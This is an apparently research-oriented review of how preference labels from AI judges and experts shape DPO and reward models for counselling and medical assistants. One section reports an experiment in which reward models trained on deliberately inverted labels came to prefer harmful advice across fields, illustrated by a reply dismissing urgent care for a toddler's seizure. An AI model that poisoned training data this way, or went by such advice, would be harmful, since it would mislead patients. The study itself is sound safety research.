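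The effect of $\beta$ fits the over-optimisation account. With the same random seed, values of 0.5 and 0.3 gave the same win rates, 38% for persistence and 61% for attunement. At 0.05, which let the model move much further from its starting point, persistence fell to 26% and attunement rose to 73%. The weaker settings had only one run each, so the size of the change is uncertain. Relabelling with a second judge had three runs and made almost no difference, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, though both judges could share a misunderstanding.

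### Rejected replies the model would never write

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with only scripted failures, which are off-policy because another model wrote them. The trained model learned to rank the preference pairs correctly nearly 80% of the time, but its own replies to clients did not change.

The DPO loss can fall substantially without any change that a client would notice. Suppose Qwen3 would write a certain scripted insult once in a million attempts, and training makes it 20 times rarer while leaving the probability of the chosen reply unchanged. The insult's log-probability falls by 3 nats, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the margin rises to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

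The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The win rates reported for the scripted failures, 48% on persistence and 54% on attunement, match those of an early pilot that used a smaller learning rate and one pass through the data instead of three. Chen and colleagues attribute the pilot's lack of effect to too small an update. The later runs changed both the training settings and the source of the rejected replies, so the comparison can't show the effect of the source alone.

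*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives some support to the general point. It describes how, in training on off-policy pairs, the gap between chosen and rejected replies keeps widening while probability shifts to the reply that was already most likely under the model, which may be neither of them. The paper weakens this effect by briefly training the model to imitate both replies before DPO, so that the rejected reply becomes one the model might produce.

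*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen replies limits how well DPO works, and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it seems to point the other way. Once a rejected reply is clearly worse than the chosen one, making it worse still may add nothing, but what the model unlearns can still depend on which fault the rejected reply shows and whether the model is prone to it.

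### How well the judge measured persistence

A language model judged all the comparisons behind the win rates in the motivational interviewing experiment, so the accuracy of those rates depends on how well it assesses persistence. Chen and colleagues raised kappa for persistence from 0.33 to 0.60 by changing the rubric to require quoted evidence.

That improvement is in agreement between two AI judges, and the two figures come from different samples of replies. It also concerns the scoring used to build the training sets. The win rates come from a much shorter prompt that asks which of two replies "better keeps the session's goal alive" and doesn't require a quotation.

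The trained human coders agreed poorly with each other when scoring single replies, with an average weighted kappa of 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. The judge agreed somewhat better with the median of their three scores, at 0.38 and 0.54. In a more relevant check of 50 side-by-side comparisons, the judge agreed with the coders' majority 76% of the time for persistence and 71% for attunement, excluding ties.

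If the judge's remaining errors were random, they would make the effect look smaller than it is. A judge that is wrong on a random 24% of pairs turns a true win rate of 31% into a measured 40%, by the same arithmetic that turned 0.9 into 0.74. A shared misconception is a greater worry. One coder mistook pushing an agenda for persistence, and the judge could be making the same mistake to a lesser degree. The trained Qwen3 used fewer directive phrases, so a judge that rewards pushiness would score it as less persistent even if it still pursued the goal, but more gently.

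The evidence is limited to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training them against confrontation alone produced softer single replies, which a judge model and probably most trained coders would rate as less persistent. Whether clients would be worse off is unknown, because a concession that looks weak in one reply may be good strategy over a whole session. The softer replies are a reason for developers to measure the quality that the labels didn't target as well as the one they did.

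### Bad labels from one field that affect others

In the motivational interviewing study, the side effect stayed within counselling. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested whether wrong labels in one field can change a reward model's judgement in others. Earlier research had found that training language models on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment.

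Two strong public reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, were each fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or personal finance. In every pair, the worse reply was labelled as the chosen one. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The rejected reply says a clinician should see the child that day, and the chosen reply says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary.

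Several precautions made it harder for the models to succeed by recognising style. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the harmful answers and the sound ones in separate passes, with similar lengths and amounts of hedging. The 799 test pairs came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and covered eight fields, including law, careers and computer security.

Before fine-tuning, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any test pair. The Llama-based model preferred it in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields after medical training, and in 97% after financial training. The effect was weakest on relationships, where the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer 55% of the time. The Qwen-based model gave similar results.

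The problem would have been hard to detect with a standard benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by about five points but stayed above that of the unmodified Qwen-based model. Its safety score fell further, by 11 points after medical training and 7 after financial training, but didn't reverse.

The spread was also incomplete. On open-ended questions outside the eight fields, the Llama-based model preferred harmful answers in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. Most of these pairs came from questions about trouble with a husband or making money quickly, which resemble ordinary requests for advice. On questions about historical figures, the model almost always preferred the sound answer. The models seem to have learned to favour plausible-sounding bad advice rather than harm in general.

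The same pairs had less effect on language models. Puri and Prakash measured which answer in each pair the model assigned the higher probability per word. DPO raised the share of pairs in which Llama favoured the harmful answer from 25% to 67% with medical data and 71% with financial data. For Qwen3, the share rose only from 23% to about 30%. None of the DPO models' 800 answers to open-ended questions was harmful, while models trained to imitate the harmful answers gave harmful responses between 1% and 8% of the time.

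Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but the comparison isn't like for like. DPO trains a reply's gain in likelihood over the reference model, whereas they measured its raw likelihood. The harmful answers could have gained on the sound ones in nearly every pair and still remained less likely. The difference in what the models wrote after training is more informative, and suggests that DPO on 1,000 bad pairs does limited damage to open-ended answers. Puri and Prakash did not train a dialogue model against the corrupted reward models, so it is unknown how much of the harm would reach the dialogue model.

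All the labels in this experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than an ordinary judge with a blind spot would produce. The control condition, in which both medical answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one, is closer to normal practice. After training on those labels, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 22% of the medical test pairs, up from none, and in 40% when the researchers retrained all its parameters instead of a small add-on. Its average margin in favour of sound medical answers fell from 36 points to 2.

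The training pairs are probably part of the explanation. The politer answers were longer, more hedged and less specific, and the harmful test answers also tended to hedge and reassure. But the loss of contrast occurred in every fine-tuned reward model, whatever the labels rewarded. A reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the last token, and narrow training made these representations more similar for sound and harmful answers. In the Llama-based model, the angle between them shrank from 28 degrees to about 4, with both politeness labels and harmful labels. Most of this had happened after 10 of the 63 training steps, when the model still preferred the sound answer in over 90% of pairs. Only the harmful labels later reversed that preference overall.

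Fine-tuning a general reward model on labels for bedside manner could weaken its ability to reject dangerous advice, even if every label is correct. To find out whether this had happened, a team would have to test the model on pairs in which the kinder answer is the harmful one.

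## Combining a few expert labels with many model labels

Expert labels are expensive because it takes a qualified person to decide which of two kind-sounding answers is harmful. Zhang and colleagues paid each of PsyCoPref's two therapists \$1,500, at about \$60 an hour. Each therapist judged 200 pairs from the dataset and 200 comparisons between the trained model and GPT-4o, and scored about 100 single replies. These roughly 500 judgements took about three minutes and cost about \$3 each. At the same rate, one expert label for each of the 34,329 training pairs would cost about \$100,000 and take some 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work.

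This is only an estimate. The therapists assessed every principle separately, and simply choosing between two replies would be quicker. The total also depends on pay. Another project, described below, paid experienced counsellors and psychologists \$15 an hour for a survey, and at that rate the total would be about \$26,000. Having a second expert label every pair would double either figure.

A team that can afford only a few hundred expert labels must choose how to use its experts. They can compare replies from a nearly finished model, label cases that are difficult for models, provide labels to train the judge model, or write its rubric. The choice matters most for wrong labels that the judge gives consistently and with high confidence.

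### Experts last

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) used expert labels at the end of training for Eeyore, an 8-billion-parameter model that plays clients with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. A good reply is therefore one that a real client with a given profile might make. The profile covers the client's background, situation, symptoms and habits of thought.

The researchers first trained the model on 3,042 real conversations to follow such profiles. The average reply then matched 96% of the attributes in its profile, as measured with GPT-4o, so two sampled replies rarely differed clearly enough to make a good preference pair. The researchers therefore altered 30% of a profile's attributes, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and had the model reply again. They used the reply to the true profile as the chosen response and the reply to the altered profile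 as the rejected one.

Two filters reduced 4,778 of these pairs to 1,933. The first kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged that the chosen reply fitted the true profile better than the rejected reply fitted the altered one. As defined in the paper, this filter never compares the rejected reply with the true profile. If the alteration changed the client's sleep problems but the counsellor had asked about work, both replies might fit the true profile equally well, and the label would be arbitrary.

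The second filter removed rejected replies that the model would be unlikely to write for the true profile, since training against them may change nothing. The chosen reply's average probability per token had to be less than twice the rejected reply's. This limit is loose for a whole reply because the ratio compounds with each token. If two 20-token replies differ by a factor of 1.9 per token, they pass the filter even though the rejected one is nearly 400,000 times less probable.

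For the second stage, ten mental health professionals, including senior psychology students, held live conversations with the model from the first stage. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the one closer to how a real depressed person with that profile would respond. They could mark the replies as equally good or equally bad. They gave 317 labels, preferring one reply in 82% of cases and rejecting both in 2%. The researchers removed low-confidence labels and trained on the remaining 250.

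This uses experts efficiently. The current model writes both replies, so authorship cannot indicate the label, and the experts spend no time on faults that earlier training has removed. At \$3 each, the 317 labels would have cost about \$950, although a live conversation takes longer than reading a prepared pair.

Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then talked to Eeyore and to two client simulators built on GPT-4o. On average, they rated Eeyore highest on all five qualities, including natural wording and fidelity to the profile, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. In an automatic evaluation, an interviewer model questioned each simulated client about its symptoms and rated the transcript. These ratings did not clearly distinguish the three systems, which all averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 on every measure.

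The experts' ratings are the better evidence, but they compare whole systems, so Eeyore's advantage could come entirely from the real conversations it learned from. Liu and colleagues ran no ablation (a test with one component removed) because expert evaluation was expensive and automatic evaluation missed subtle differences. The contribution of the expert stage is therefore unknown, but it may be small. If both stages used the same batch size of eight, the experts' labels produced about 31 updates to the model, compared with about 240 from the first stage.

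Experts could test the expert stage directly by comparing replies from the model before and after it, without knowing which was which. At \$3 each, 100 comparisons would cost \$300 and would usually be enough to detect a 65% preference for one version.

### Experts on uncertain cases

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, ask people to label only the pairs on which a model's label looks doubtful. Their method works in rounds:

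1. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The reward model scores the pairs it has just learned from. A large gap in favour of the chosen reply means that the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap means that the pair lacks clear features or contradicts the pattern.
3. People relabel a batch of the doubtful pairs. The method reverses the most contradictory labels automatically.
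4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the model labels that look safest. The process then returns to step 2.

After the last round, the reward model relabels the full dataset.

On general assistant conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human preferences 74.7% of the time. When people labelled 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. On summaries of forum posts, human labels for 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labelling randomly chosen pairs, the improvement per human label was about 16 times as large in the first dataset and 5 times as large in the second.

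The benefit of the human labels depended on how they were used in training. In a smaller test on the assistant conversations, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at 75.7%, close to where it started. Adding human labels gave 75.8% when they were not repeated and doubtful model labels were not removed, and 87.7% when both steps were taken. Adding a few hundred expert labels to a large set of model labels without these steps may therefore barely improve accuracy.

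The method saves effort only if the doubtful labels are the wrong ones. In the earlier example, a judge labelled 10,000 pairs and favoured the dangerous reply in 700 of the 1,000 that involved a hidden risk. A reward model trained on these labels would learn the preference for dangerous replies as a pattern, so the 700 wrong labels would look correct. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look correct, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. In this example, that is fewer than ten pairs, which would include less than one wrong label on average.

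The 300 correct labels would be the ones that looked doubtful. Reviewers would confirm them, and repeating them in training might gradually correct the pattern. However, the method could reverse the most contradictory ones before anyone checked them. If the judge chose the dangerous reply every time, there would be no contradictory labels to investigate.

### Experts training the judge

Expert labels can affect many more pairs if they are used to train a model that labels or scores the rest. Google did this for AMIE, training its reward model on the six sets of pairs listed in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*.

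| What the two responses were | Pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a consultation | 470 | Clinical expert |
| Advice on cardiology cases | 1,473 | Expert's answer better by default |
| Advice on breast cancer cases | 100 | Expert's answer better by default |
| Replies in a consultation | 2,184 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Explanations of exam answers | 191 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Summaries of health records | 65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

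Experts labelled 46% of the pairs overall, but Gemini labelled 82% of those comparing consultation replies, the task closest to what AMIE does with patients. The experts' consultations covered 464 common conditions. Gemini's covered the same conditions and another 628 uncommon ones, so no expert checked the replies about uncommon conditions, where a model's knowledge is probably weakest.

The default rule that the human answer always wins in the cardiology and breast cancer sets also seems to conflict with Gemini's preferences. In a separate test on 20 scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred AMIE's management plans to human-written ones in 75% to 95% of comparisons, which Google saw as a sign of bias towards model-written text. The experts and Gemini labelled different pairs, so the reward model received both sets of preferences without a direct comparison between them. Google describes matching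 the style of the answers only for the cardiology pairs, so style could help to reveal the winner in the breast cancer set.

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated psychiatric hospital for testing language models as doctors. The researchers used expert labels on uncertain cases to train five small judge models, not a dialogue model. The judges assess empathy, interviewing, clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment plans.

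Twenty language models each played the doctor three times in each of 200 cases. Five leading models then scored the results from 1 to 5 and explained their scores, using rubrics agreed by experts. When enough of the five gave the same score, their evaluations became examples for the small judges to imitate, which produced 45,236 examples. When too few agreed, a clinician picked the evaluation whose score and reasoning fitted best. Evaluations with the same score as the clinician's pick became the chosen responses in 3,823 DPO pairs, and the others became the rejected responses.

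One decision by a clinician can produce several pairs. If five evaluations give scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the clinician picks one with a 3, both evaluations with that score count as chosen. Each can pair with the three rejected ones, making six pairs. The 3,823 pairs may therefore come from far fewer decisions. The clinicians also had to pick one of the five evaluations, even if all five were poor.

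Unlike *Eeyore*, this study measured what the expert stage added. On 200 evaluations from 40 new cases, the untrained judges exactly matched the experts' scores 36% of the time. Training them to imitate the five models raised this to 64%, and training on the clinicians' choices raised it to 79%. The expert stage added nine matches out of 40 each for empathy and interviewing, but only three each for notes and treatment plans.

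The test was easier than real use because it kept only evaluations on which all three experts agreed, leaving out the ambiguous cases that the clinicians' labels should help with most. Yang and colleagues also report that a general judge matched the experts only 22.5% of the time, but all three of its reported results are identical to those of the untrained Qwen3-8B on empathy, so the comparison is weak evidence about leading models.

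The trained judges' scores for human experts make it unclear whether the scores are valid. When psychiatrists and psychologists played the doctor, they averaged 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, below every language model in the published results. They also scored 2.54 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 3.14 for the model QwQ-32B. Yet the experts scored 83% on a measure of naming and ranking the right disorders, while QwQ-32B scored 26%.

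Two things may explain these results. The experts scored highest for interviewing, which Yang and colleagues link to efficient, goal-directed questioning, and doctors who question patients this way may spend fewer words on sympathy. The diagnostic rubric is also designed to assess the written argument instead of the conclusion. But if a developer used these judges to label preference pairs, the labels could favour a well-argued wrong diagnosis over an expert's brief correct one.

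Clinicians saw only cases on which the five leading models disagreed. If all five miss the same danger, their agreed score becomes a training example that no clinician has checked. Suppose each model misses a certain danger 30% of the time. All five would miss it in about 0.2% of cases if their misses were independent, but in 30% if they all missed it in the same cases. Such overlap is a real concern because the model judges in Vu and colleagues' therapy study agreed more with one another than with the therapists.

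Expert labels can also guide a judge without further training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)*, which describes general reward models, the judge receives the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight pairs that people have already labelled. In counselling, an expert's labels on pairs about relapse could guide the judge when it labels pairs about a similar client.

### Experts writing the rubric

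Writing a rubric probably takes the least expert time per label, because the same rubric applies to every pair. For example, PsyCoPref's seven principles determined the labels on all of its pairs.

A rubric can prevent a confident error that its writers anticipated. MentalHospital's rubrics set maximum scores for some serious faults. A clinical note without a mental status examination cannot score above 2 out of 5, however well it reads. The same limit applies to a diagnosis that names disorders without applying their diagnostic criteria. The judge must also start at the highest level and move down until quotations from the text support the score.

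A similar limit in a counselling rubric would stop warmth from outweighing danger, which happened in the invented PsyCoPref scores. But a rubric can't cover every danger in advance, and PsyCoPref's rubric left out the need for a psychiatric assessment. A judge can also apply a sound criterion badly, as GPT-4o did when it marked the Polish legal examination.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

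To find unexpected errors, experts need to label pairs chosen without regard to the judge's confidence. Xia and colleagues propose a version of DPO that uses such a sample to correct the judge's labels. They warn that simply mixing human and model labels does not generally remove the judge's bias, which fits the result in *RLTHF*.

Suppose the judge labels $N$ pairs, and both the judge and an expert label a random sample of $n$ pairs. Let $\mathcal{L}_J$ be the DPO loss on a pair with the judge's label and $\mathcal{L}_E$ the loss with the expert's label. The corrected loss is

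$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge's pairs}} \mathcal{L}_J \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{expert sample}} \big(\mathcal{L}_J - \mathcal{L}_E\big)$$

If the two sets of responses come from different sources, the method also reweights the sample to match the judge's pairs.

When the expert and judge agree, $\mathcal{L}_J - \mathcal{L}_E$ is zero and the pair adds no correction. When they disagree, let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of the judge's choice. The difference is then

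$$-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$$

Subtracting this adds $m/n$ to the loss, so training reduces the margin and moves the model towards the expert's choice. With 34,329 judge labels and 200 expert labels, one disagreement influences training more than 170 times as strongly as a single judge label. This lets a small sample correct a large dataset, but an expert's careless mistake has the same influence.

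In the earlier film-review experiment, this correction raised the trained model's win rate from 84% to 93%, close to the 96% achieved with entirely correct labels. The "human" labels in this test came from GPT-4o-mini, and the errors were random, so the result does not show how the method would handle systematic errors.

In principle, a correction based on a random sample of expert labels should handle systematic errors better than the correction for random errors does. In the example of 10,000 pairs, a random sample of 500 would contain about 50 with a hidden risk, and the judge would mislabel about 35 of them. That is 7% of the sample, the same proportion as the 700 wrong labels in the full set, so on average the correction cancels the errors. The formula for random errors made the labels on risky pairs worse. With only 35 examples, however, the model might memorise the corrected pairs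 without learning to recognise hidden risks in other pairs.

A judge that agrees with experts more often reduces the need for expert labels. In Xia and colleagues' analysis, the error due to the small expert sample depends on the square root of $d/n$, where $d$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with experts and $n$ is the number of expert labels. Halving $d$ therefore reduces this error as much as doubling $n$.

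*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that generate images. It reports results that match or exceed those of training on human labels alone, but it does not test dialogue.

### Finding confident errors

The designs differ in whether an expert would see a pair that the judge had labelled wrongly but confidently.

| Design | Example | Can it catch a confident error? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts last | Eeyore | Sometimes, if the error comes up in a conversation and only one of the two replies contains it |
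| Experts on uncertain cases | RLTHF | Rarely, and not if the judge makes the error every time |
| Experts training the judge | AMIE, MentalHospital | Yes, if experts also label pairs on which the judge is confident, which MentalHospital's clinicians did not do |
| Experts writing the rubric | PsyCoPref | Only if the rubric covers the error and the judge recognises it |

The best way to catch the judge's confident errors is to have experts label a random sample and use those labels to train or correct it. This will usually improve overall accuracy more slowly than sending experts the uncertain cases, because many of the sampled model labels will already be right. A team could split its budget between the two, but it should keep the random sample separate so that the error rate on difficult pairs doesn't distort its estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

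A random sample may contain too few dangerous cases. About 2% of PsyCoPref's client messages concern crises or safety, so 200 random pairs would include about four. If the judge were wrong on half of all such pairs, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing none of those errors. Even two errors might look like ordinary noise.

For the same \$600, developers could draw 100 of the 200 pairs from crisis messages and expect to find about 50 errors. They would choose pairs by subject rather than by the judge's confidence, and weight the results to reflect how rarely such messages occur. Some of these pairs would need more than one expert. The three psychiatrists who used a shared rubric disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm, and in a small sample one expert's opinion could change the labels for the whole subject.
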